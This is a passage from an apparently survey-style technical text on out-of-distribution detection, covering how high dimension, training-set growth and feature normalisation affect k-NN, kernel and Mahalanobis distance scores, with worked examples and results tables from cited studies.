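Suppose the training data are standard Gaussian and the score is the mean squared distance from an input x to the training points. With many training points, this equals d + |x|². For ID inputs, |x|² has mean d and standard deviation √(2d), as Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026) note in *GICDM*. Shifting the inputs by a vector of length √20, about 4.5, adds 20 to the average score. At d = 10, the ID standard deviation is 4.5, so the shift raises the average score by 4.5 standard deviations and AUROC is about 0.98. At d = 1,000, the standard deviation is 45, so the same shift raises the average score by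 only 0.45 standard deviations and AUROC is about 0.62.

A perfect density model would do no better, because the log density of a standard Gaussian is −|x|²/2 plus a constant, which ranks inputs exactly as this score does. But a detector given the direction of the shift could measure inputs along that direction alone, and its AUROC would be above 0.999 at any d. The data still contain the information needed to detect the shift, but the distance score obscures it by adding in variation from the other 999 directions.

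More dimensions help when they contain part of the difference, as the table shows.

| How OOD inputs differ from ID inputs | Average increase in score | Standard deviations at d = 10 | At d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shift of fixed length √20 | 20 | 4.5 | 0.45 |
| A shift of 0.3 in every coordinate | 0.09d | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| A 10% larger standard deviation in every coordinate | 0.21d | 0.5 | 4.7 |

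In the last two rows, concentration helps the detector because ID scores fall into a relatively narrow band, and a small change repeated in every coordinate moves OOD scores out of it.

Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, simulated the unfavourable case. They placed the centres of 10 or 100 Gaussian classes at a distance of 10 from the centre of the OOD inputs. FPR95 increased as they raised the dimension d from 100 to 1,000 with this distance fixed. The expected squared distance to a class mean is d for the class's own members and d + 100 for OOD inputs, and this gap of 100 shrinks from 7.1 standard deviations to 2.2 as d rises. FPR95 was also higher with 100 classes than with 10, because an OOD input is then more likely to lie fairly close to some class mean.

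### No length scale restores the contrast of an RBF kernel

The RBF kernel, exp(−r²/2l²), turns these distances into similarities. For standard Gaussian data, r² is close to 2d for almost every pair of points, so with l = 1 the kernel is about e^(−d). At d = 1,000 this is 10⁻⁴³⁴, which ordinary 64-bit arithmetic rounds to 0. A Gaussian process with this kernel then gives its full prior variance to every new input, so the variance can't distinguish inputs that resemble the training data from those that don't.

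To avoid this, l² must grow in proportion to d. With l² = d = 1,000, a typical kernel value is e^(−1) = 0.37, but about two thirds of all pairs have values between 0.35 and 0.385. With 100 training points and little label noise, the variance of the Gaussian process is about 0.64 for a typical ID input. The shift from the last example raises this variance by about 0.007, while the variances of ID inputs differ from one another by about 0.016. The ratio is again about 0.45, so adjusting the length scale makes the kernel values usable but doesn't make the shift easier to detect.

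If only the ranking matters, working with logarithms avoids the rounding problem. Morteza and Li's score, for example, is the logarithm of a sum of RBF kernels centred on the class means, with l = 1 in their simulation. Logarithms don't help with the variance of a Gaussian process, because computing it means subtracting the tiny kernel terms from 1.

### Hubs and antihubs

High dimension also changes which points are neighbours. In *Hubs in Space*, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) counted how often each point appears among the k nearest neighbours of the others. The average count is always k, but in high dimensions the counts become uneven, an effect called hubness. A few points, called hubs, are among the k nearest neighbours of very many others, while many points, called antihubs, are among those of few or none.

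They measured it by the skewness of the counts, which is 0 for a symmetric distribution and large when a few counts are very high. For 10,000 standard Gaussian points and k = 5, the skewness was 0.12 in 3 dimensions, 2.1 in 20 and 19.2 in 100.

Hubs form because some points lie slightly closer to the centre of the data than others. Two independent high-dimensional Gaussian points x and y are almost perpendicular relative to the centre, so |x − y|² ≈ |x|² + |y|². A small |y|² therefore brings y closer to nearly every other point. In three dimensions, most of 10,000 points have very close neighbours, so centrality hardly matters. In 100 dimensions, no point has a really close neighbour, so being slightly more central is often enough to make a point one of another's nearest neighbours.

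Salvy and colleagues attribute hubness to differences in density, including the sudden drop at the edge of the data. They show that points spread evenly over a sphere have no hubs even in high dimensions, because none is more central than another. Placing real feature vectors on a sphere did not remove the hubs, since real data do not cover the sphere evenly. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) therefore goes too far in describing hubness as a generic consequence of high-dimensional geometry, independent of the data's distribution.

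Intrinsic dimension matters more for hubness than the number of coordinates does. Across 50 real data sets, Radovanović and colleagues found that hubness, measured by skewness, had a rank correlation of 0.80 with estimated intrinsic dimension and 0.62 with the number of coordinates. They also shuffled each column separately, which keeps the values but destroys correlations between columns. Skewness rose in most of the high-dimensional sets. In one set with 216 features and an estimated intrinsic dimension of 8.5, it rose from 0.8 to 5.5.

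A k-NN detector uses only the distance to a neighbour, not whether that neighbour is a hub. The cause of hubness still affects the detector, because central inputs tend to have smaller k-NN distances. An ID input far from the centre of its cluster may therefore be flagged as OOD, while an OOD input near the centre can go undetected. In an example from Salvy and colleagues, real and generated points lie on spheres of different sizes and never overlap, yet in high dimensions the generated points can be closer to the real points than the real points are to one another.

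One remedy divides the distance between two points by the square root of the product of their average distances to their own neighbours, which makes neighbour relations more symmetric. This is risky for OOD detection because an unfamiliar input is far from its neighbours, and dividing by that large average removes part of the evidence that it is unfamiliar. Salvy and colleagues developed a separate procedure for new points, partly because the best existing correction ranks a new point's neighbours but gives no corrected distances to them.

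### How much data a density estimate needs

The bandwidth h that best balances the two parts of a kernel density estimate's error, h⁴ and 1/(Nh^d), is proportional to N^(−1/(4+d)). The average squared error then falls as

N^(−4/(4+d))

In one dimension the exponent is −0.8, so ten times as much data cuts the error by a factor of 6.3. In 100 dimensions the exponent is −0.038, and ten times as much data cuts it by only 8%.

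Ignoring constants, matching the accuracy of 100 points in one dimension takes about 250 points in 2 dimensions, 4,000 in 5, 400,000 in 10 and 4 billion in 20. By this measure, the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would be enough for 7 dimensions but not for 8.

These figures describe the error in the estimated density, but a detector only needs to rank inputs well. If the data have a low intrinsic dimension, neighbour distances also shrink at the faster rate for that dimension. But if the intrinsic dimension varies between regions, the same k-NN distance corresponds to different densities in different places, so ranking inputs by distance is no longer the same as ranking them by density.

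### Covariance estimates that inflate Mahalanobis distances

Mahalanobis distance assumes Gaussian classes, which avoids estimating a density without a fixed form, but it still needs a covariance matrix. With d features, this matrix has d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries, or about 2.1 million for d = 2,048.

Suppose we estimate the mean and covariance of one Gaussian class from N examples. The average squared Mahalanobis distance of those same examples is exactly d. For a new example from the same class, the expected value is

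d · (N + 1)/(N − d − 2)

With d = 2,048, the inflation factor is 1.7 at N = 5,000 and 14.7 at N = 2,200. When N ≤ d, the estimated matrix has no inverse.

The inflation comes from inverting a noisy covariance matrix. Even if the true variance is 1 in every direction, 5,000 examples with 2,048 features give estimated variances that range from roughly 0.13 to 2.7 across directions. Dividing by an estimate of 0.13 makes ordinary variation look extreme. Distances for the training examples aren't inflated, because the matrix was fitted to them. A threshold set on the training examples would therefore reject almost every new ID input, and it has to be set on held-out data instead.

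A factor shared by all inputs does not change their ranking, but the noise in the matrix also makes the score worse at separating ID from OOD inputs. When N and d are both large, the noise reduces the number of standard deviations by which a small shift stands out to about √(1 − d/N) times its noise-free value. For 2,048 features, this factor is 0.77 at N = 5,000 and 0.26 at N = 2,200.

Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, demonstrated both effects with simulated data in 2,000 dimensions. They conclude that with 5,000 training examples the distance could not distinguish ID inputs from OOD inputs shifted by 8. The t-statistic they used to measure separation rose from 39 with 5,000 examples to 154 with 50,000, but a t-statistic grows with the number of points tested even when the overlap between the groups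 stays the same. If each group had as many test points as there were training examples, the two values correspond to AUROCs of about 0.71 and 0.75. Knowing the covariance exactly would raise the AUROC to only about 0.76, so the high dimension causes most of the difficulty in this example and estimation error causes much less.

They also tested real features from a ResNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10. The network produces 2,048 features per image, and each class has 5,000 training images. The table gives AUROC for Euclidean distance to the class mean, two versions of Mahalanobis distance, and the local outlier factor (LOF).

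| OOD set | Euclidean | Mahalanobis, shared covariance | Mahalanobis, one covariance per class | LOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.874 | 0.782 | 0.859 | 0.872 |
| House numbers | 0.930 | 0.911 | 0.893 | 0.930 |
| Random noise | 0.988 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

Estimation error alone cannot explain these results. The shared covariance uses all 50,000 images, so its inflation factor is only 1.04, compared with 1.7 for the per-class version. It still did worse on CIFAR-100, probably because the classes differ in shape, which a shared covariance ignores. On ImageNet, a shared covariance estimated from 1.2 million images has almost no inflation, so inflation cannot explain the poor Mahalanobis results that Sun and colleagues found there.

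### Training on subspaces

Ghosal, Sun and Li (2024) argue in *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* that high dimension limits k-NN detectors. Their example is 50,000 points spread evenly through a cube with sides of length 1 in 2,048 dimensions. A smaller cube that contains 10 of the points on average must hold 10/50,000 of the volume, so its sides must be (0.0002)^(1/2048) = 0.9958 long. The ten "nearest" points are therefore spread across almost the whole range of every coordinate. This calculation assumes that the points fill all 2,048 dimensions. In 10 dimensions, the sides would be 0.43 long.

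They also prove a bound for the k-NN density estimate. Let Δ(m) be the true difference in average density between an ID region and an OOD region when there are m features. The estimated difference is at least

Δ(m) − O((k/N)^(1/m) + k^(−1/2))

The error terms are almost the same as in the rate that Sun and colleagues cite, and the first term again approaches 1 as m grows. Using fewer features reduces this term but may also reduce Δ(m), which suggests that an intermediate number of features is best.

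Subspace nearest neighbour changes how the network is trained. An ordinary network computes each class score by multiplying every feature by a weight and adding up the products. The modified network adds up only the largest products, a quarter of them in the CIFAR-100 experiments, so each class relies on a small set of features. The detector then computes the usual k-NN distance on normalised feature vectors. On CIFAR-100, average FPR95 over six OOD sets fell from 47.21% to 31.25%, and classification accuracy rose slightly, from 75.14% to 75.59%. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as near OOD, FPR95 fell from 58.3% to 50.1%.

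The improvement is substantial, but the bound does not explain it. The CIFAR-100 network has 342 features. With k = 20 and N = 50,000, the first error term is 0.977 for all 342 features and 0.913 for a quarter of them. Only about 11 features would bring it down to 0.5. The detector also still uses the full 342-entry vector, because the restriction applies to the class scores during training.

Ghosal and colleagues trained three networks that each used a quarter of the features per class, selected in different ways. This comparison separates the effect of how many features are used from the effect of which ones are used.

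| Features used for each class score | FPR95 on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|
| All (ordinary training) | 47.21% |
| A random quarter | 42.21% |
| The least relevant quarter | 63.96% |
| The most relevant quarter | 31.25% |

Selecting features at random accounts for 5 of the 16 percentage points gained, and selecting the least relevant features made detection much worse than with ordinary training. So which features the network learns to rely on matters more than how many it uses. Performance also got worse when each class could use only 5% of the features, which fits the prediction that using too few features loses information.

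### Distances that did not collapse

Image segmentation is a harder test for k-NN detectors, because the network labels every part of a scene and the detector has to find unfamiliar objects among familiar ones. Galesso, Argus and Brox (2022), in *Far Away in the Deep Space*, tested k-NN detection on driving scenes. In most experiments, they compared local feature vectors with 100,000 stored ones. The k-NN distances still varied, and they separated familiar from unfamiliar regions better than a score computed from the network's class scores.

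Two of the networks had 384-entry feature vectors but gave very different results. The table reports average precision, which is high when the regions the detector ranks as most unusual are unfamiliar.

| Network | k-NN distance | Class-score method |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, a convolutional network | 40.9% | 40.0% |
| ViT, a vision transformer | 79.5% | 56.4% |

Galesso and colleagues then retrained both networks with feature vectors of other sizes. ConvNeXt detected unfamiliar objects much better with smaller vectors, while ViT did best at its original size. The researchers suspected this was because a transformer divides its features among several "heads", each of which can attend to different parts of the image. ConvNeXt's detection also improved when they divided its 384 features into three separately computed groups.

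They conclude that high dimension harms k-NN detection to some extent, though not catastrophically. The ConvNeXt result supports this, but the ViT result shows that fewer features are not always better. Both networks had the same number of features, so that number cannot explain why k-NN distance worked so much better on one than on the other.

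## What happens as the training set grows

A training set can grow by adding more examples of the same kinds or by adding new kinds. More examples of the same kinds shrink the distances between neighbours. New kinds put training points closer to inputs that used to be unfamiliar, though some new kinds usually have far fewer examples than others. Either way, the data takes more space to store and more time to search.

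### How fast neighbour distances shrink

Suppose that near some point the data have intrinsic dimension D and density p. A ball of radius r around the point then holds about N·p·c·r^D of the N training points, where c is a constant. Setting this number equal to k gives the distance to the k-th neighbour:

r_k ≈ (k / (N·p·c))^(1/D)

For a fixed k, the distance therefore falls as N^(−1/D).

| Intrinsic dimension | Data needed to halve the distance | Distance left after 100 times as much data |
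|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times as much | 10% |
| 10 | about 1,000 times | 63% |
| 20 | about a million times | 79% |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ times | 95% |

A larger training set makes some OOD inputs easier to detect by distance, but not others. If a gap τ separates an OOD input from the ID region, its nearest neighbour never comes closer than τ, while the distances of ID inputs keep shrinking. The OOD input therefore becomes easier to distinguish, although in 100 dimensions nobody could collect enough data to see the effect. If the OOD input lies in a thinly populated part of the ID region, its distance shrinks by the same factor as those of ID inputs, so more data reduces noise but otherwise leaves the ranking unchanged.

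### Odd examples and the choice of k

With k = 1, a single photograph of an aeroplane labelled "dog" makes every similar aeroplane look in-distribution, and a larger training set is more likely to contain such a photograph. If one training image in 100,000 shows an aeroplane, a set of 10,000 has about a 10% chance of including one, and a set the size of ImageNet (1.28 million) would include about 13. Setting k = 50 is enough to ignore those 13, but not the 100 or so in a set of 10 million. To keep ignoring odd examples that make up a fixed share of the training set, k has to grow in proportion to N.

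In density estimation theory, k should grow more slowly than N. Balancing the two terms of the error bound for k-NN density, (k/N)^(1/D) and 1/√k, makes k proportional to N^(2/(D+2)), so in 10 dimensions a hundred times as much data would only about double k. But this rule is meant to give accurate density values, which a detector doesn't need. Sun and colleagues tried ten values of k between 1 and 5,000 on ImageNet. The best was 1,000 with all the stored images and 10 with a random 1% of them, which fits proportional growth.

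Gu, Akoglu and Rinaldo (2019), in *Statistical Analysis of Nearest Neighbor Methods for Anomaly Detection*, derived finite-sample error rates for a score with this proportionality built in. The score, called "distance-to-measure", averages distances over a fixed fraction of the data instead of a fixed number of points.

Experiments on other kinds of data are also evidence against using k = 1. *COMET* (2026), which detects anomalies in time series, tried 1, 3, 5, 10 and 20 neighbours. On one of its accuracy measures, a single neighbour did worst on four datasets, and the best number varied from 3 to 20 depending on the dataset. *Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection* (2020) mixed anomalies into the training images and found that detection got somewhat worse as their share rose.

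Another remedy is to repair the stored features. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that some ImageNet training images have extreme feature values and lie closer to certain OOD images than to most familiar ones. For each feature, they compute the training-set mean and a maximum deviation from it, then clip the stored values to that range. They don't change the features of new images. This lowered the FPR95 of k-NN by 5.65 percentage points on iNaturalist's plants, which they count as near OOD.

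### What the 1% test shows

Sun and colleagues' subsampling test is the best-known evidence on whether large training sets harm distance scores. For a contrastively trained network, FPR95 was 38.47% with all of ImageNet and k = 1,000, and 39.18% with a random 1% of it and k = 10. For a network with ordinary training, the 1% sample did slightly better, with an FPR95 of 54.32% compared with 54.68% for the full set.

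So little changed because, in the formula, the distance r_k depends on k and N only through k/N, which stays the same when k is scaled down with N. The smaller k only reduces precision. The relative error in the share of data inside the ball is roughly 1/√k, or 3% for k = 1,000 and 32% for k = 10. Because the distance varies with the D-th root of that share, the resulting errors in the distance are about 0.2% and 1.6% if D is 20.

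So the test is good evidence that having more training examples does not by itself make the distance useless, as long as k increases too. It provides little evidence about other kinds of growth. The network had trained on all of ImageNet in both cases, so the test does not show how well features learned from less data would work. A random 1% of the images still covers all thousand classes, with about 13 images each, so the variety of the training set hardly changed.

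In *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity*, Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) varied only the dataset size in a similar test, so k presumably stayed fixed. The table gives k-NN's AUROC, averaged over near and far OOD sets.

| Share of training images used | CIFAR-10 images per class | AUROC | CIFAR-100 images per class | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5,000 | 0.922 | 500 | 0.817 |
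| 10% | 500 | 0.917 | 50 | 0.801 |
| 1% | 50 | 0.889 | 5 | 0.270 |
| 0.1% | 5 | 0.082 | – | – |

An AUROC of 0.082 is far worse than guessing and means the score ranked inputs almost exactly backwards. The most likely cause is that k had become too large for the number of images in each class. If k was 50, as in Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, then with 50 stored images the 50th neighbour is the farthest one. If the training cats are at 0 on a line and the dogs at 10, the farthest training point is 10 away from a new cat at 0 but only 5 away from an aeroplane at 5, so the aeroplane looks more familiar. On both datasets the collapse came at five images per class.

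Canevaro and colleagues also tested NAC, a detector based on how well the training data cover each neuron's range of activity. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC rose from 0.893 with 0.1% of the images to 0.931 with 1%, then fell to 0.871 with all of them. A plausible reason for the fall is that, with enough images, even rare levels of activity count as covered, including those that OOD images produce.

### More kinds of training data

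Adding new classes fills in parts of the feature space where OOD inputs might fall. Morteza and Li proved a version of this for Gaussian classes whose centres all lie at distance α from the centre of the OOD inputs and √2·α from one another. Their score adds up the similarities to all the class means. Each extra class raises the average score of OOD inputs more than that of ID inputs, because it lies closer to the OOD inputs than to the other classes. The gap between the two averages therefore shrinks steadily, and their formula implies that it vanishes at 1 + e^(α²/4) classes, which is about 520 for α = 5 and 70 billion for α = 10. The effect can therefore be decisive or negligible, depending on how far apart the classes are. The arrangement is pessimistic because every new class is as close to the OOD inputs as the old ones.

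*MOS* (Huang and Li, 2021) measured how the number of training classes affects out-of-distribution detection with softmax confidence. As the number of ImageNet classes rose from 50 to 1,000, with 700 images per class, FPR95 rose from 17% to 77%. The total number of images also grew twentyfold, but more images alone are unlikely to make a classifier worse at detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

For distances, the closest thing to such an experiment is a comparison across standard benchmarks. The AUROCs in the table come from *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026). ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K, and both benchmarks use the same OOD sets.

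| Training data | k-NN, near OOD | k-NN, far OOD | Softmax, near OOD | Softmax, far OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.880 | 0.907 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.802 | 0.824 | 0.803 | 0.778 |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.816 | 0.932 | 0.833 | 0.901 |
| ImageNet-1K | 0.711 | 0.902 | 0.760 | 0.852 |

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both have 50,000 training images, so the drop between them cannot come from training set size. On ImageNet, k-NN lost 0.105 on near OOD inputs and only 0.030 on far ones, as expected if new classes mostly fill the space close to existing ones. But the network also changes in these comparisons. With more classes, its task is harder and it may learn different features. A cleaner test would keep one network fixed and add classes only to the stored features.

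Mixing data sources can also make detection worse. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) uses an image-generating model instead of distances to stored points, and its detection was often worse after training on several merged medical datasets than on a single one.

As a remedy, Huang and Li sort the thousand classes into eight broad groups, such as animals and plants, and train the network to predict "others" in every group to which an image does not belong. An image is suspect if the network predicts "others" in all eight groups, so detection depends on eight fairly easy decisions instead of a thousand hard ones. Average FPR95 was 40.0%, compared with 77.0% for softmax confidence and 81.7% for Mahalanobis distance on a network trained without groups.

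### Rare but valid inputs

A varied training set is dense in some places and sparse in others. Suppose that 990 of every 1,000 familiar inputs are common kinds of dog and 10 are a rare breed. A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs rejects 50 of every 1,000, which could include all 10 of the rare dogs.

Sparsity lengthens neighbour distances less when the intrinsic dimension is higher. If the rare breed has a hundredth of the density, the formula for r_k makes its neighbour distances 10 times as long in 2 dimensions but only 1.6 times as long in 10. A large k guards against odd examples, but it can also make small classes look less familiar. ImageNet's smallest class has 732 training images, so with k = 1,000, at least 268 of the neighbours of a new image from that class must come from other classes. If those classes are far away, the k-th neighbour is too.

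One solution is to set a separate threshold for each class so that 95% of held-out images from that class pass. Each new input gets the threshold of its predicted class. This keeps rare classes from being rejected too often, but it accepts a wider region around them. It also needs enough held-out data for each class. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, which leaves each class's acceptance rate uncertain by about 3 percentage points.

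Roady, Hayes and colleagues (2019), in *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?*, compared a separate threshold for each class with a single threshold for all classes, using a network trained on 500 ImageNet classes. AUROC was 0.825 with separate thresholds and 0.823 with a single one when the OOD images were scenes, and 0.786 and 0.785 when they came from the other 500 classes. However, they applied the thresholds to class scores, and ImageNet's classes are all roughly similar in size, so there was little unevenness to correct. Datasets with a few huge classes and many tiny ones would be a better test.

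The other solution adjusts for the neighbourhood instead of the class. The local outlier factor, for example, compares a point's density with that of its neighbours. This also works without labels and when density varies within a class. But such a score doesn't distinguish a rare breed from a small cluster of mislabelled aeroplanes, and only someone who looks at the images can tell which should count as familiar.

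### Memory and search

ImageNet's 1.28 million feature vectors of 2,048 numbers take up about 10.5 GB at 4 bytes per number. Exact Gaussian processes scale much worse, because N training points require a matrix of N² kernel values. For ImageNet, that matrix takes up about 13 TB at 8 bytes per value. Solving a linear system with it takes time proportional to N³, so doubling the data multiplies the time by eight.

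A k-NN search is fast by comparison. In Sun and colleagues' ImageNet tests, comparing a new image with every stored vector added about 3 milliseconds. Storing 1% of the vectors takes about 105 MB, and the extra time to search them was too small to measure.

Larger collections require approximate search. A common method sorts the stored vectors into cells in advance and searches only the cells closest to the new input. If ImageNet is divided into 1,000 equal cells and the detector searches 10 of them, it makes about 14,000 comparisons instead of 1.28 million. The search sometimes misses a true neighbour in an unsearched cell and so overestimates the distance. Setting the threshold with the same approximate search compensates for this on average.

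Yahiaoui and colleagues replace the stored vectors with boxes. They divide each class's training images into clusters and record the smallest and largest value of every feature in each cluster. One version of their score counts how many features of a new input fall outside the best-fitting box of the predicted class. The number of clusters is the square root of the number of images in the class, or about 35 for a typical ImageNet class. The boxes for the last layer's features take up roughly 0.6 GB, about an eighteenth of the size of the full set of vectors.

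On those features alone, the boxes did about as well as k-NN. Their AUROC on far OOD sets was 0.925 against k-NN's 0.930 for CIFAR-10, and 0.835 against 0.824 for CIFAR-100. On near OOD sets, their AUROC was about 0.006 lower than k-NN's in both cases. Adding features from earlier layers improved far detection further but made near detection on CIFAR-100 worse. A single extreme training image can stretch a box, and adding more images can't shrink it. Yahiaoui and colleagues suggest leaving out training images that the network misclassifies or classifies with low confidence.

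### Models trained on much of the web

Researchers often define OOD inputs by their labels, as Sun and colleagues do by testing on images from classes that the training set lacks. That definition does not work for a model pretrained on much of the web, because the model has no fixed list of classes and its training data includes almost every common kind of image. For such a model, "outside the training data" could mean either that the pretraining data contained nothing similar or that the input does not belong to the task.

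The first meaning is hard to measure and not very informative. Storing 512 features for each of a billion images would take about 2 TB, and outsiders often have no access to the data. If one image in a million shows an obscure machine part, the collection contains a thousand of them, and a detector with k = 50 would classify the part as familiar even if the model learned nothing useful from them. Web data also contain many duplicates, so the 50 nearest neighbours could all be copies of the same picture.

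The second meaning needs only a small reference set for the task. *Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection* did not train its features on the normal images, and it could detect anomalies accurately with as few as 10 of them. The medical study likewise found that a model trained on about 90,000 images from PathMNIST, a dataset with different subject matter, detected unusual images in BloodMNIST better than models trained on fewer than 10,000 normal BloodMNIST images.

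Distance to such a reference set no longer measures whether the model was trained on similar data. If someone uses a web-trained model to sort cats from dogs, the detector should flag an aeroplane even though the model may have been trained on millions of aeroplane images. A photograph can also lie close to the reference images and still show something the model learned very little about.

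## How scaling the features changes the distance

A feature vector has a direction and a length, and Euclidean distance depends on both. Two networks could map the same images to the same directions and still give them different nearest neighbours, because one network produces longer vectors for some images than for others. Feature normalisation removes this effect by dividing each vector by its length. Whether it helps depends on what information the lengths carry about the inputs, which varies between networks.

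### A short vector can look close

For two vectors u and v separated by an angle θ, the squared distance is

|u − v|² = |u|² + |v|² − 2|u||v| cos θ

Suppose a new cat photograph and its nearest training photograph both have feature vectors of length 20, 10° apart. The distance between them is 3.49. An aeroplane photograph has a feature vector of length 2, and its nearest training vector has length 4 and is 40° away, so the distance is 2.78. A detector with k = 1 rates the aeroplane as more familiar, even though its direction matches the training data much less well. After normalisation every vector has length 1, so the squared distance between two vectors at an angle θ is 2 − 2 cos θ. The distance is then 0.17 for the cat and 0.68 for the aeroplane, so the detector rates the cat as more familiar.

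Sun and colleagues found that normalising the features of their contrastively trained ImageNet network lowered the FPR95 of k-NN distance by 61.05 percentage points, to 38.47%. Without normalisation it must have been about 99.5%, which is worse than the 95% that random scores would give. ID images had longer feature vectors than OOD images, so even similar ID images could lie far apart. The gain is probably larger than usual, because contrastive training mainly compares the directions of vectors and does little to keep their lengths similar.

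Normalisation also discards the length of each feature vector. Two vectors with the same direction and lengths of 2 and 20 are 18 apart before normalisation and 0 apart after it. If an OOD input differs from the training data only in the length of its feature vector, it cannot be detected from distances between normalised vectors.

### What Mahalanobis distance already corrects

Mahalanobis distance is immune to some changes of scale that affect k-NN distance.

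| Change to the features | k-NN ranking | Mahalanobis ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply every vector by the same number | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Multiply one feature by a number | Can change | Unchanged |
| Divide each vector by its own length | Can change | Can change |

If a test point is at (0, 0) and two training points are at (3, 0) and (0, 4), the first training point is nearer. Doubling the first feature moves that point to (6, 0) and makes the second nearer. Mahalanobis distance compensates for the doubling because the estimated variance of that feature becomes four times as large. Mahalanobis distance cannot compensate for normalisation, which multiplies each input by a different number.

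Adding a constant to the diagonal of the covariance matrix, a common way to make the matrix invertible, removes this immunity. *COMBOOD* (2026) points out that a large constant makes the score approximately proportional to Euclidean distance. Whether a constant is large depends on the scale of the features. If vectors with 512 features are normalised to length 1, the average variance per feature is at most 1/512, or about 0.002, so a constant of 0.01 would outweigh it. With vectors of length 20, the average variance can be as high as 0.78, and the same constant would have little effect.

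### Testing the two Gaussian assumptions

The Mahalanobis score assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and that all classes share one covariance matrix. Müller and Hein tested both assumptions to explain why a more accurate model did worse with this score. SwinV2-B, a transformer with 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet, had an FPR95 of 58.2% on NINCO, while a vision transformer (ViT) with 84.5% accuracy had an FPR95 of 31.3%.

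Samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian all have nearly the same length, so feature lengths provide a simple test of the first assumption. Müller and Hein fitted the usual Gaussians to SwinV2-B's 1,024 features and compared the lengths of samples from them with the lengths of the real training features. The real features varied far more in length than the samples, both within and between classes, and some were extremely long. The ViT's feature lengths were roughly what a Gaussian would give.

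With the class means subtracted, the features of SwinV2-B and DeiT3, another transformer, had extreme values along single directions much more often than a normal distribution would produce.

The test of the shared covariance compared each class's variance with the shared variance along random directions and averaged the squared relative difference. A class whose variance was 50% higher than the shared variance in every direction would score 0.25.

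| Network | Raw features | Normalised features |
|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| DeiT3-B | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| ViT-B | 0.05 | 0.05 |

With about 1,300 training images per class, sampling noise alone would give only about 0.002. So the classes differ in spread even in the ViT, although much less than in the other two networks.

These failures matter because they make the score depend largely on feature length. On SwinV2-B, inputs with longer feature vectors got larger distances, whether they were ID or OOD. Müller and Hein confirmed this by rescaling only the OOD features. The detector caught every OOD image when they doubled the length, but it accepted all of them when they halved it, and it also accepted a vector of zeros.

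A Mahalanobis detector accepts the zero vector because it can lie closer to some class mean than a typical training image does, much as the centre of a high-dimensional Gaussian has a higher density than a typical sample. Black or single-colour images often produce short feature vectors, which may explain why the detector misses them. In a test on 17 types of synthetic image, it accepted at least 10% of the images for 10 types with SwinV2-B and for 14 types with a network based on CLIP. After normalisation, it accepted fewer than 10% of the images of every type with either network.

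### Normalised Mahalanobis distance on 44 networks

Müller and Hein's remedy, Mahalanobis++, normalises the training features to a fixed length before computing the means and covariance, and does the same to the features of each new input. Vectors of fixed length cannot be exactly Gaussian, but the normalised features came closer to a normal distribution along single directions. On NINCO, SwinV2-B's FPR95 fell from 58.2% to 31.3%. The ViT's rose from 31.3% to 35.7%, as one might expect for a network whose feature lengths were not a problem.

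The table gives FPR95 averaged over the five OOD sets commonly used with ImageNet. The k-NN detector normalises its features throughout.

| Network | Mahalanobis, raw | Mahalanobis, normalised | k-NN |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 41.6% | 26.7% | 40.0% |
| ViT-B | 25.7% | 28.3% | 54.3% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 49.5% | 52.0% | 67.8% |
| ResNet-50, contrastive training | 95.5% | 44.5% | 47.0% |
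| Average of 44 networks | 42.5% | 34.9% | 48.9% |

Normalisation helped 41 of the 44 networks. Two of the three exceptions were ViTs trained with the same "augreg" recipe of data augmentation and regularisation, and the third was the ordinary ResNet-50. The benefit of augreg training is fragile. Another ViT that started from an augreg network but used different settings in its final stage of training had a raw Mahalanobis FPR95 of 69.8% on NINCO.

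Normalised Mahalanobis distance had a lower average FPR95 than k-NN on all 44 networks, which reverses the ranking that Sun and colleagues reported in 2022. Normalisation explains only part of the reversal, because raw Mahalanobis distance also beat k-NN on average. The choice of network matters too. k-NN did far better than raw Mahalanobis distance on Sun and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50, which had an accuracy of 75.1%, but did worse on Müller and Hein's ordinary ResNet-50, which has the same architecture but an accuracy of 80.9%.

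On the contrastive ResNet-50, which is closest to the network behind the strongest k-NN results of 2022, normalisation did change the order, but the 2.5-point lead came almost entirely from the near OOD sets. On the far sets, normalised Mahalanobis distance and k-NN were nearly equal, at 26.6% and 26.8%. So the 2022 result was not simply a mistake, but it doesn't hold for most current networks.

Even after normalisation, the shared covariance fitted some classes better than others. With a threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images, Mahalanobis distance on SwinV2-B rejected at least one image from 634 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes using raw features, and from 728 using normalised features. If the rejections were spread at random over all the test images, 50 per class, about 920 classes would have at least one.

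### Are the features of unfamiliar inputs shorter?

Sun and colleagues found that OOD images have shorter features, and several other papers treat this as a general rule. Park, Chai and colleagues (2023) offer a theoretical reason in *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They measure length as the sum of the absolute feature values and show that, under certain conditions, this sum equals the highest class score of a simplified classifier whose weights are all +1 or −1.

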